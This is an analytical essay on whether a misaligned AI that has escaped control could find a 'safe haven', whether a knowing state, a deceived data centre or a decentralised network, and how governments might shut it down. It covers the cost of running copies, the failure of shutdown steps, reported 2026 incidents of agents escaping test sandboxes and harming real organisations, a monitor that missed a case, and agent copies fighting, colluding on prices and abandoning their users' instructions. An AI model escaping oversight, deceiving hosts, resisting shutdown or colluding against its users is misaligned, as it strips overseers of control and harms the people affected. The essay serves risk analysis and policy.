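An agreement between the United States and China could slow the development of dangerous AI, but it would do little about a misaligned system already beyond its developer's control. Such a system would need somewhere to keep running, much as Kinahan needed somewhere to live. Nobody has reported an AI system using a safe haven, so the evidence comes from theory, accidents during tests in 2026, and the havens people already use.

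### Whether people can copy what an AI does

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world in which misaligned AI controls 1 percent of all resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The assumption is that people, with the help of aligned AI that pursues their aims, can copy whatever the misaligned AI does to gain influence. If the misaligned AI makes money by trading shares, for example, their AI can do the same.

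The name comes from board games such as Hex, in which an extra piece on the board never hurts its owner. The second player can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

Christiano takes the arithmetic from Jessica Taylor. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each can expect to end up with as much as the AI does. The AI then finishes with about 1 percent, the same share it started with.

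A one-time advantage would not change this much. If the AI doubled its resources at the start, it would hold 2 units out of 101, or just under 2 percent. A lasting advantage would be more serious, and the AI might have one if humanity is divided. Governments spend money arming against each other, duplicate each other's work and take years to agree on rules. A single AI system, or many copies with the same aim, might avoid most of those problems.

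Suppose the AI's resources grow by 10 percent a year, while humans' resources grow by only 5 percent because such disputes halve their growth. The AI's share rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent after 50 years and to half after 99 years. These rates are invented, but they show why a small, permanent loss of growth from coordination problems can matter more than a large head start.

Havens add to this disadvantage, and a misaligned AI's use of them is hard to copy. If the AI grows faster in a country without safety rules, people can match it only by moving their own AI projects there or dropping the rules at home. Either would increase the danger that the rules were meant to reduce. The symmetry argument is also about shares of influence, so it is not very reassuring if 1 percent of the world's resources is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the people who control the other 99 percent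 would not be helped by being able to cause the same catastrophe.

### Four premises and three kinds of host

The case for worrying about havens has four premises. In this section, "host" means whoever controls the machines an AI runs on, or the territory where those machines are located.

1. Stopping the system requires nearly every possible host to refuse it.
2. At least one host will accept it, or will not know what it is running.
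3. The system can get to that host and pay its way there.
4. Other states cannot reach it there.

The last three premises must all hold for the same host, and such a host is harder to find than it may seem. North Korea might accept such a system and could keep foreign police out, but it has few advanced chips. The operator of a data centre in Virginia has plenty of chips and might be deceived about its customer, but American courts can give it orders.

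Much also depends on what the host knows.

| Kind of host | Why it does not refuse | Closest earlier case | What others can use against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing host | It profits from the system or wants to harm its rivals | Russia and ransomware gangs | Sanctions, trade and threats |
| Deceived host | It thinks it is serving an ordinary customer | A bank whose client hides behind a shell company | Information, because it would probably cooperate if it knew |
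| No clear host | The machines have many owners, and none of them controls the whole system | Decentralised crypto platforms | Orders to each owner separately |

### How many hosts have to refuse

Suppose every possible host refuses with the same probability, and each decides independently. The table shows the chance that at least one accepts.

| Possible hosts | Each refuses with 99% probability | Each refuses with 99.9% probability |
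|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 190 | 85% | 17% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The middle row is close to the number of countries in the world, and the bottom row is closer to the number of data centres. Very reliable refusal is usually enough to keep the AI from finding a host when there are 10 possible hosts, but not when there are 10,000. Real decisions would not be independent, since a credible warning could make thousands of data centres refuse at once, and a convincing lie could deceive many of them.

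Few places could host the training of a leading AI model, because it needs scarce and visible hardware. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The places that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the places that could have produced it. Even the strict treaty drafted at MIRI would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored.

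The first premise is plausible for a system that only has to survive. It is much less plausible for one that needs to train a successor or run many thousands of copies, because only a limited number of sites could support that, and most of them belong to large companies that governments can identify. A system that survives on a few machines could still do harm, for example by breaking into hospital computer systems, but it would be far from controlling even 1 percent of the world's resources.

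### Why a host might accept

A government that knowingly sheltered a misaligned AI would endanger itself, which is a good reason to expect governments to refuse. States have sheltered many criminals, but usually ones who harmed only people outside the country. Russian ransomware gangs write programs that shut down on computers with Russian keyboards, and their leaders live where Russian police can punish them if they attack Russians. A government would have less power to punish an AI that also had copies abroad.

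The AI would also have reason to be wary of a haven, because whoever owns the machines it runs on can switch them off or hand them to another government. In Konrad and Stolper's model of bank secrecy, clients avoid a haven they expect to give in to pressure, and an AI capable of planning could reason the same way.

For both reasons, a deliberate bargain seems less likely than Russia's arrangement with its gangs, but it is still possible. A government that was losing a war might accept the risk, or wrongly believe that it had the system under control. It might also distrust a warning that the system was out of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The report defines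 loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. If Washington told a rival that the rival's most profitable AI system met that definition, the rival might suspect a commercial motive.

A private individual could also knowingly host a misaligned AI. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay about the 2026 incidents, reports that several people, some of them wealthy, have told its author they intend to release AI agents that answer to nobody. Some see this as performance art, and others think software can never be unsafe. One such person could provide an AI with machines and money in a country whose government knew nothing about it.

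### Hosts that do not know

A misaligned AI would need much less from a host by deceiving it than by bargaining with it, because a data centre customer can hide behind an anonymous company, just as a bank customer can.

Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the deception goes further. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and begins to extract payments. The firm does not notice because the agent gives it false records. The original model's developer has no control over the adapted version, and the data centre's operator sees no reason for suspicion because the firm pays its bills.

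All three companies would probably help once they understood what was happening. The problem with a deceived host is therefore detection, and remedies that work on an unwilling state, such as sanctions, would either not help or make things worse.

Governments could easily confuse the two. For *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND ran four sessions of an exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or someone else. If the attack came from machines in a country that had been deceived, the victim could retaliate against a government that would have switched the machines off if asked.

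### Machines with no clear host

Some projects already aim to run AI agents that no single person can stop. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) studies agents on decentralised networks, where people rent out their computers and software matches these machines with users. An agent can hold cryptocurrency and pay for the machines it uses. On some networks, a machine's owner cannot see what it is computing, and on at least one platform the person who launched an agent cannot shut it down alone.

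Hu and Rong call this infrastructural sovereignty, because the agent's independence comes from the technology, not from a state. An agent can have more or less of it, depending on how well the underlying systems resist interference. Responsibility is spread among the designers, the owners of the machines, the people who govern the network's software and its investors, and each can plausibly say that someone else should act.

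*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that could earn enough to keep themselves running and expand. Someone might create one for profit or as an open-ended experiment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that it could keep running after its operator lost interest or disappeared, so investigators might find nobody in charge.

Decentralised networks are only partly comparable to havens. Each computer in a network, like any data centre, is subject to the law of the country where it stands, so police could order every owner they found to switch it off. But finding enough owners quickly would be difficult, and some will live in countries that do not cooperate. Large models also run badly on scattered home computers, which limits what these networks can host at present.

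### What happened in 2026

The third premise is that the system can reach a host and pay its own expenses. In the summer of 2026, several leading AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are the closest thing to direct evidence, though none was an escape.

In the best-known case, an agent using two OpenAI models got out of its test environment and was on the internet for days before anyone noticed, according to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). It then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the models' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, as Hyperdimensional explains, and the agent did not try to copy them or find other machines. OpenAI could have switched the agent off at any time if it had known about the escape.

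Anthropic found four cases of its own and published an assessment of them. In each, one copy of a model was working alone on an exercise that an outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no aim beyond the task. One model tried and failed to pay for a service it needed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe.

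Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against real people and organisations during its tests, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Scientific American reported that most of this behaviour came from an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport blames the companies, calling it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent hacking tools and let it run for days without watching it. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but negligence does not explain everything the models did. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely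 harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent.

The incidents are mixed evidence for the third premise. They show that current models can work on real systems for a day or more without supervision and disregard the harm they cause. But no model appeared to try to keep itself running, which it would need to do before it had any use for a haven.

*Sovereign Agents*, a report published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in autumn 2026, makes a similar distinction. The fullest account of its contents is *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent. According to Hermes, the report distinguishes a persistent agent, which operates outside human control but has a fixed task, from a sovereign agent, which pursues its own survival with no end point. It places the 2026 incidents in the first group.

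A minimally sovereign agent could keep itself hosted and change its own goals. The report lists five further abilities that would make it more dangerous: acquiring resources, multiplying, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. It predicts that sovereign agents will be possible soon, if they are not already. Somani and colleagues also list early signs of autonomous replication among the warnings researchers have reported. None of this shows that a system could complete the whole sequence outside a laboratory while people were trying to stop it.

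### Paying for the machines

Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a capable AI agent depends on a large model that costs money every hour, so it has to earn enough to cover that expense. Hyperdimensional describes this as the only built-in limit on how far such agents could spread.

If one copy of the AI needed eight advanced chips that rent for $3 an hour each, it would cost about $210,000 a year to run. A ransom of $400,000, the median in Coveware's recent cases, would pay for almost two years. A thousand copies would cost $210 million a year, nearly a quarter of what all ransomware gangs together are thought to have earned in 2025. A modest income could therefore support a few copies, but a large population would need a big and probably conspicuous business.

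Hyperdimensional predicts that competition among agents seeking honest work would push their pay down until it barely covered their costs, and that many would turn to crime as a result. It also acknowledges that operating independently may be so unprofitable that few agents manage it.

People may also give an AI money. Hu and Rong describe Truth Terminal, a social media account run by an AI that the researcher Andy Ayrey created as a performance-art experiment. It asked the investor Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in Bitcoin. Its supporters launched a cryptocurrency that was briefly worth $1 billion on paper. Truth Terminal had a human creator and wide publicity, so it is weak evidence about an AI in hiding, but it suggests that some people would willingly support one.

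### Whether others could reach it

The United States might struggle to stop an AI system even on its own territory, so the fourth premise may not depend on foreign havens. Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an out-of-control AI fast enough.

If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic option would be a court order, which takes time. Cutting the grid connection might not work, because data centres have backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the right building.

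The finding covers only a moderately dangerous system on machines that somebody can identify. In an obvious national emergency, officials might act before settling the legal questions. The paper also leaves out systems that could quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Cutting the power would probably not stop them.

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps, from mildest to most drastic. They discuss only American authority over American sites. The last column of the table applies their steps to machines in a country that refuses to help.

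| Step | Who would act | What other governments could do if the machines were in a haven |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | Watch their own networks for attacks |
| Cut access voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | Ask companies at home to cancel the system's accounts |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Stop only the copies on the developer's own machines |
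| Close the site | Data centre operator | Ask the haven's government or courts |
| Force a disconnection | Network companies | Block some traffic outside the haven |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Nothing without the haven's consent, short of sabotage or force |

The first step can fail even outside a safe haven. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its incidents, and one missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the systems involved as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning.

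Other governments would still have some of the chokepoints they use against gangs and banks, because the system would need network connections, replacement chips and probably some way to pay people outside the haven. Cutting these off would work slowly, and a host with its own chips and money could do without some of them for years.

Force would be easier to justify legally here than against a foreign training run, because the system might already have attacked other countries. Some governments, including the United States, hold that a state may defend itself against attackers in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to stop them. But many others reject this view, and most cyberattacks would not count as an armed attack that permits a military response.

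### Why slow closure can be enough

A haven can matter even if it is partly within reach, and other states do not have to close it immediately. Suppose every running copy of a system leads to one new copy every 30 days, and defenders find and shut down each copy after 20 days on average. Thirty copies then leave about 20 successors, and the system eventually dies out.

Now suppose that one copy in ten runs in a haven and lasts a year. The average life of a copy rises from 20 days to 54.5, so 30 copies leave about 55 successors and the population grows. If pressure on the haven cuts the life of copies there to 100 days, the average falls to 28 days. Thirty copies then leave 28 successors, and the population slowly dies out again.

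The example assumes that new copies can always find machines and money, which is doubtful given the hardware and cost limits. It also assumes that defenders are equally fast everywhere outside the haven. Still, it gives a reason to value a haven's partial cooperation, even if its government takes months to respond to a request. Defenders' speed outside the haven also matters, because if they needed 40 days instead of 20, the system would grow even without a haven.

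Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains substantial control over resources before anyone detects it. Participants in RAND's exercise were more pessimistic about their scenario, in which the agents had already spread widely. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

### An AI may not need a haven

A misaligned AI might not need a safe haven, because it could run in ordinary data centres in cooperating countries or on computers it had broken into. The 2026 incidents support this objection. The agent that attacked Hugging Face spent days on the internet while its weights were on OpenAI's machines, and it needed no shelter from a foreign government. The company that built a misaligned AI would almost certainly be its first host.

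This objection delays the risk but doesn't remove it. Until someone discovers the system, an ordinary data centre is the better place for it, because it has more chips and faster connections, and a large electricity bill there isn't suspicious. After discovery, cooperating hosts start to refuse the system, and a host that won't cooperate becomes valuable only then. Criminals behave similarly. Kinahan moved to Dubai after the shooting in Dublin made him conspicuous, and tankers took the Russian flag after governments sanctioned them.

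Deceived hosts are therefore the more urgent concern, because they are numerous, they have the best hardware, and the system would need them first. A knowing host matters most for a system that has already survived an attempt to stop it. That scenario requires more of the third premise to be true than public evidence so far supports. Holdout states would still make the last part of a clean-up much harder and could turn a temporary failure into a lasting one.

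### When copies fight each other

The worry about the difficulty of coordinating assumes that the AI side does not share it. Anthropic tested this in research published in August 2026 and described in SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Researchers gave three copies of the same model conflicting jobs, telling each to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. The copies ran for four hours, and none knew at first that the others existed.

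Every model tested concluded that the other agents were deliberately blocking it and tried to disable or outlast them. Older models often ended the conflict by force or left it unresolved. Mythos 5 negotiated a truce in 98 percent of its runs, though the most advanced models often locked out their rivals before making peace. A common origin was not enough to make the copies cooperate from the start.

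The truces are less reassuring than the fights, because the agents got better at cooperating with each other by becoming less faithful to their users. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* quotes a passage of Anthropic's report in which some agents agreed to hold a contest for the best-performing program. The losers then gave up the shared code to the winner and abandoned their users' instructions.

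Agents with compatible aims have less reason to conflict. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents in a simulated market began coordinating their prices within a few rounds and continued after the researchers removed their means of communication. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together.

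Groups of agents also make mistakes that a single agent might avoid. In another test, each agent held some evidence for the right answer, but the information they all had favoured a wrong one. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a LessWrong post about the research, the agents had to share their own evidence and persuade the group, and more capable models did better.

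These results weaken the assumption that an AI opponent would be perfectly united. But the agents that fought had received contradictory orders from different users, and copies that shared one long-term aim would not have that reason to fight. The trend also weakens the objection. Newer models settled their conflicts far more often than older ones, and three copies of Mythos 5 usually reached a truce within four hours.

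### Preparing before an emergency

Several governments have debated kill switches, which are powers or devices for shutting down an AI system in an emergency. In July 2026, two American congressmen introduced a bill to give the federal government that power (Computer Weekly, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide to shut a system down and neglect how to carry out that decision.

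Britain's government rejected calls for a national kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) gives one argument against such a switch, that it would not stop a superintelligence built in the United States. A kill switch in any other country would also fail to stop copies of an AI that were already running abroad.

Better information would make hosts harder to deceive. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, coordinate better with each other and require companies to report incidents. Data centres could also check who their large customers are, as banks are supposed to. The banking record suggests that these checks would miss a lot, particularly when a company's true owner is hidden, but a large user of advanced chips is easier to notice than a bank account.

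Hyperdimensional proposes giving every AI agent a permanent identifier that links it to a responsible person or marks it as having none. Law-abiding agents without an owner could then work and trade, while businesses would refuse to deal with those that committed crimes. The essay opposes banning ownerless agents altogether because a ban would push them into crime. This argument has some force if such agents are inevitable, as the essay assumes, but if they are not, a legal market would help them acquire the resources that make them hard to contain.

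CNAS would hold people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm that follows, according to Hermes. The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Even a clear law would not deter someone who released an agent from a country that ignored American judgments.

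The think tank's other proposal is a standing group of companies and public agencies, modelled on the one that began fighting the Conficker computer worm in 2009. That group needed help from the bodies that manage internet domain names in more than 100 countries and territories, and it got most of that help without a treaty. It largely prevented the worm's creators from controlling the computers they had infected, but millions of those computers still carried the worm years later because their owners never removed it.
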